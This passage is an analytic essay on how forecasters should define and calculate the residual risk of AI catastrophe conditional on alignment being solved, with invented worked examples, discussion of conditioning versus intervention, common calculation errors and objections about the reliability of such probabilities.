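A condition can be checked if people who looked at some future world could agree on whether it held there, without having to ask what the forecaster meant by "solved". Most of the published estimates fail this test, because their authors left at least one of the four questions about the solution unanswered. A forecaster can avoid the problem by working in this order:

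1. Fix the outcome and the period.
2. Choose the reading of "solved": method known, systems aligned or no takeover.
3. Answer the four questions: what the systems are aligned to, which systems the solution covers and for how long, what it costs, and who uses it.
4. Estimate the risk from each route to catastrophe that the condition leaves open.
5. Combine the routes.
6. Change one answer at a time and see how far the result moves.

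### Outcome, period and condition

The outcome comes first because it has no default definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people include different scenarios in "doom" and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability.

An estimate is easier to check if its outcome is one that people could recognise on a particular date. "Permanent" loss of control is not such an outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will, and they recommend that anyone who measures failure to recover by a date should report exactly that. A forecaster could follow this advice with an outcome such as "at the end of 2100, humans are extinct, or all but a small ruling group have no means of changing how the world is governed". This would include a dictatorship that went on to collapse in 2101, but people alive in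 2100 could tell whether the outcome had occurred.

The arithmetic in an estimate won't show whether a forecaster used inconsistent periods. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's six-premise argument, with instructions to pick a time frame before entering any probabilities. The program never uses the time frame in its calculations, so someone who thinks of 2050 for one premise and 2100 for the next will get an answer that looks as valid as a consistent one.

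Carlsmith's definition is a good pattern for the condition because it lists separate requirements that an observer could check one by one. But some of them are harder to check because they concern what people can do with superintelligent AI, whether or not they have done it. If a regime has never asked its AI to cure a disease, an outsider may not know whether the regime could use it to do so. It is easier to check what developers have done, such as whether every company training models above a certain size uses the method.

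### One set of beliefs under four conditions

The numbers below are invented. The first row covers accidents such as an aligned system building a faulty successor. "Harmful use by people" covers misuse, seizures of power and war.

| Route to catastrophe | Intent alignment | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of aligned systems | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful use by people | 8% | 1% |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 6% | 2% |

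There may also be a non-adopter, somebody able to build a dangerous system who doesn't use the alignment method. Suppose one appears with a probability of 10% if the method is cheap and 50% if it is costly, and that a non-adopter causes a catastrophe 30% of the time. The risk from this route is then 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, with a cheap method, and 0.50 × 0.30, or 15%, with a costly one. (The formula given earlier for several outsiders could replace these figures.)

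To combine the routes, treat them as independent, multiply the chances of avoiding each one, and subtract the product from 1.

| Condition | Chance of avoiding every route | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment, everyone uses the method | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.960 | 4% |
| Intent alignment, everyone uses the method | 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.94 = 0.856 | 14% |
| Intent alignment, cheap method, use is optional | 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.97 = 0.830 | 17% |
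| Intent alignment, costly method, use is optional | 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.728 | 27% |

Someone could therefore publish either 4% or 27% as the risk that remains once alignment is solved, without changing any of their beliefs.

When everyone uses the method, "solved" means that the systems are aligned. When use is optional, it means only that a method is known. A forecaster who meant "no takeover" would not have to consider cost or adoption. They would leave out failures of aligned systems and, if non-adopters cause harm only through takeovers, harm from non-adopters too. The remaining risk would then be 1 − 0.92 × 0.94, or about 14%, under intent alignment and 3% under value alignment.

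Changing one answer at a time shows which ones matter. Moving from value alignment to intent alignment adds about ten points when everyone uses the method. Making a cheap method optional adds less than three. Making the optional method costly adds another ten, but cost makes no difference if everyone uses the method anyway, so it would be misleading to attribute ten points of the risk to cost without saying that adoption is optional. The comparison between cheap and costly methods also holds harmful use at 8% in both cases. If a cheap method gave more people access to obedient AI and raised that figure to 12%, the residual risk would be 21%, and the gap would shrink from ten points to less than seven.

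All four results assume that the solution keeps working on each new generation of systems. Replacing the 1% for failures of aligned systems with the 18% from the earlier example of ten risky handovers raises the second result from 14% to 29%, a larger increase than any other single change in the example produces.

A complete statement of the second estimate might read:

> This estimate assumes that, until the end of 2100, every developer able to build an AI system that could take over uses a method that makes the system try to do what its user wants, whatever the method costs. On that assumption, the probability is about 14% that, at the end of 2100, humans are extinct or all but a small ruling group have no means of changing how the world is governed.

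The sentence is clumsy, but a reader can disagree with it without first having to guess what it means.

### When the routes are related

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each catastrophe is valid only if the routes to them are independent under the stated condition, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress in their treatment of extinction, collapse and disempowerment. The routes probably aren't independent here, because a world with weak governments is more exposed both to harmful use and to a gradual loss of influence.

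The mistake hardly matters when the risks are this small. Suppose that half the worlds are badly governed, with a 14% risk from harmful use and 11% from gradual loss, while the other half face 2% and 1%. The averages are still 8% and 6%, but the two dangers tend to occur in the same worlds. The residual risk under intent alignment falls from 14.4% to 14.1%.

The possible error grows with the risks. However the routes are connected, the total can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of them all. For a costly, optional method, these limits are 15% and 30%. A forecaster can do better by estimating the risk from each route assuming that no earlier route has led to catastrophe, much as Carlsmith estimated each premise assuming that the previous ones were true. The multiplication is then exact even if the routes aren't independent.

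Each estimate should also include whatever help aligned systems would provide. Carlsmith hopes that superintelligent AI will provide "transition benefits", such as better coordination between governments and protection against less cautious developers. If so, a forecaster can't simply reuse today's risk of war, because aligned systems might reduce that risk or might help each side fight.

### Learning of a solution and bringing one about

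Even when an estimate defines its condition precisely, "if researchers solve alignment" could mean either that the forecaster learns they have solved it or that somebody makes sure they do. The two readings give different estimates whenever the things that help people solve alignment also affect the other dangers.

Another invented example has a hundred possible worlds. Fifty are competent, with careful developers and capable governments. Each of these has an 80% chance of solving alignment and, if it does, a residual risk of 5%. Each of the other fifty has a 20% chance of solving it and, if it does, a residual risk of 35%.

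Alignment gets solved in 40 of the competent worlds and ten of the others. Somebody who learns that it has been solved should therefore think there is an 80% chance of living in a competent world. The residual risk is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%

Now suppose that a solution arrives in every world, competent or not. Its arrival says nothing about which kind of world this is, so the chance of a competent one is still 50%, and the residual risk is

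0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20%

Statisticians write the first quantity as P(catastrophe | solved) and the second as P(catastrophe | do(solved)). *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. Competence plays the same part in the earlier example as wealth and health do in this one.

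The essay criticizes futarchy, a proposal to make decisions using conditional prediction markets, which cancel bets unless a stated event happens. Suppose a market on Tesla's share price cancels its bets unless the company's chair fires Elon Musk. Traders may bid low even if they think a new chief executive would do slightly better, because a firing would suggest that the chair hates Musk and may go on to damage the company. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* already made the general argument in 2015. A market on AI catastrophe that cancelled its bets unless researchers solved alignment would have the same problem, so its price would be closer to the 11% than to the 20%.

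In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson disagreed that the distinction undermines such markets. He argued that traders and the people they advise should use the same kind of conditional probability, but didn't take a position on which kind. That may be enough when everyone has agreed on the question beforehand, but it doesn't help a reader who finds a published estimate of 11% and wants to know what a research grant would achieve.

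A forecaster planning for the 2040s, for example, should use 11% as the remaining risk if researchers have solved alignment by then. A funder deciding whether to pay for a solution should start from 20%, because funding one doesn't make the rest of the world more competent.

Even the 20% figure may overstate the value of the funder's project. Half of the hundred worlds would have solved alignment without the money. The funder makes a difference only in the other 50, of which ten are competent and 40 are not. The remaining risk across those 50 is (10 × 5% + 40 × 35%) / 50, or 29%. Suppose a world without a solution has a 60% risk of catastrophe. A funder who used the 11% figure would expect a solution to remove 49 percentage points of risk in the worlds where the money mattered, but it would remove only 31. A small grant might help only the worlds that had nearly succeeded without it, and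 if these were mostly competent, the remaining risk in them would be closer to 5%.

How the solution comes about also matters, because the 20% estimate is for a solution that arrives without changing anything else. A funder who achieved it by training regulators or persuading companies to slow down might also make some of the less competent worlds competent. One respondent to Bensinger's survey noticed a version of this problem, reasoning that a civilisation willing to make a huge safety effort would probably be better governed too.

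Learning that alignment has been solved doesn't necessarily lower the estimated risk from other dangers. Alignment may be most likely to be solved in worlds where AI is already doing the research at great speed, and those worlds may also have the least time to prepare for new weapons. If so, the 11% is too low, and the correct figure could even be above the 20%.

For the same reason, the residual risk is a poor target for policy. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an intervention can change which catastrophes remain possible, so a conditional probability can get worse even as the overall risk falls. Suppose a programme gives the alignment method to 20 more of the less competent worlds. The residual risk among worlds with a solution rises from 11% to 18%, because the added worlds are more dangerous than those that already had the method. But if worlds without a solution have a 60% risk, the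 overall risk across all hundred worlds falls from 35.5% to 30.5%.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake to spot is subtracting the takeover risk from the total without then dividing by the chance of no takeover. For the original hundred futures this gives 10% instead of 12.5%, and for Critch's estimate 50% instead of 77%. When this mistake has been made, the takeover risk and the supposed residual risk add up to the total. The error also makes people who think takeover is likely seem less worried about the remaining risk than they are. If the takeover risk rose to 60% and the remaining 40 futures were exactly as dangerous as before, subtraction would give 5%, although the correct figure would still be 12.5%.

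Forecasters can also change which outcome they are counting partway through an estimate. They may count a takeover only if it is permanent, but count any misuse that kills millions of people, even though the survivors might recover. One sign of this is that the descriptions of the routes end in different outcomes. Suppose the 8% for harmful use in the worked example came from multiplying a 32% chance of a disaster by a 25% chance that humanity never recovers from it. A forecaster who forgot the second step would enter 32%, and the residual risk under intent alignment would rise from 14% to 37%.

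A forecaster can fix this by multiplying the probability of each disaster by the chance that it leads to the chosen outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki give an identity in which existential risk equals the chance of a catastrophe times the chance that it ends in a permanent loss, plus the chance of a permanent loss without one. People often drop the last term. A gradual loss of influence may never involve a disaster, so a forecaster who starts by listing disasters will miss it.

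A third error is to count non-adopters' systems under misuse. If a company skips the alignment method and its system seizes power, the event is a takeover, even if the company was reckless, because nobody intended the system to seize power. If the misuse figure would fall a lot with full adoption, it probably includes non-adopters' systems, though it might fall slightly for other reasons. If three of the eight points for harmful use came from those systems, the residual risk with full adoption would be 12% instead of 14%. With a cheap, optional method, the same three points would be counted twice, making 14% look like 17%.

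Stolen models are harder to classify, because retraining one can lead to either misuse or a takeover. A workable rule is to ask whether any person intended the harm.

Finally, a forecaster can define alignment so that nothing can go wrong. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives this formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. The terms p₃ and p₄ cover the ways an AI that has taken over could fail to be well aligned and corrigible (willing to accept correction). If there is no takeover, p₂ is zero and so is p(doom). If the AI takes over but is both well aligned and corrigible, p₃ and p₄ are zero, so p(doom) is zero again. The formula treats that case as "cornucopia", and it has no term for a dictator with an obedient AI.

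This is a reasonable simplification for an economic model of what happens when AI takes over, but it can't be used to estimate residual risk. The problem is recognizable when the estimate is zero and no evidence could change it. For example, if learning that three more dictators had acquired aligned AI wouldn't change the estimate, the zero comes from the definition. A milder version is harder to notice. Someone might define aligned systems as those that "benefit humanity", estimate a residual risk of 1%, and credit alignment research for the low figure, even though the definition had already excluded most of the dangers.

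### The objection from imprecision

This may seem like too much care for numbers that are mostly guesses. Christiano claimed only half a significant figure of precision for his, which, taken literally, is enough to distinguish 10% from 30% but not from 15%.

The objection holds for small differences. In the worked example, the difference between 14% and 17% doesn't matter, and writing 14.4% would be silly. But going from 4% to 27% is about a sevenfold change, much larger than the twofold swings in Christiano's answers from day to day. A forecaster whose numbers are only good to within a factor of two still has reason to settle a question that can change them that much.

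Errors can also cancel out when one person compares two conditions. Suppose the forecaster was in a gloomy mood and all the risks in the example should be half as large. The lowest result falls from 4% to 2% and the highest from 27% to 14%. If the risks should all be twice as large, the results are 8% and 49%. The highest stays about six to seven times the lowest. The errors cancel only if the forecaster is wrong in the same direction about everything. Someone who overestimates non-adoption and underestimates harmful use will get the comparison wrong too.

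In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper objection. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar past events, a reliable theory, or a good track record, and that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the experienced forecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. That difference is far larger than the one the choice of condition makes in the worked example.

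Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. Residual-risk estimates are even harder to score, because if nobody solves alignment, the condition never comes true.

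Some evidence favors numbers over vague words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to match common verbal expressions of likelihood, and found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The answers to those questions eventually became known, though, and skill at them may not carry over to questions about extinction. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. This is true of progress, but it makes estimates of the risk remaining after alignment hardly any easier to score.

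A better reason for stating conditions carefully is that it lets people find out what they disagree about. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long dispute among environmental groups, oil companies and fishermen over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Once they had a shared model, they argued about particular assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. This is one success story, chosen by people who build such models, and engineers know far more about oil platforms than anyone does about superintelligence. Still, two people who report 4% and 27% can discover by comparing their conditions that they hold the same beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

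Narayanan and Kapoor might accept this, since they don't object to academic forecasting and think forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their complaint is about governments, which owe the public a justification when they restrict what people can do. Stating an estimate's condition can't provide that justification. A government that wanted to restrict open models because of the 8% estimate for harmful use would still have to explain where the 8% came from.
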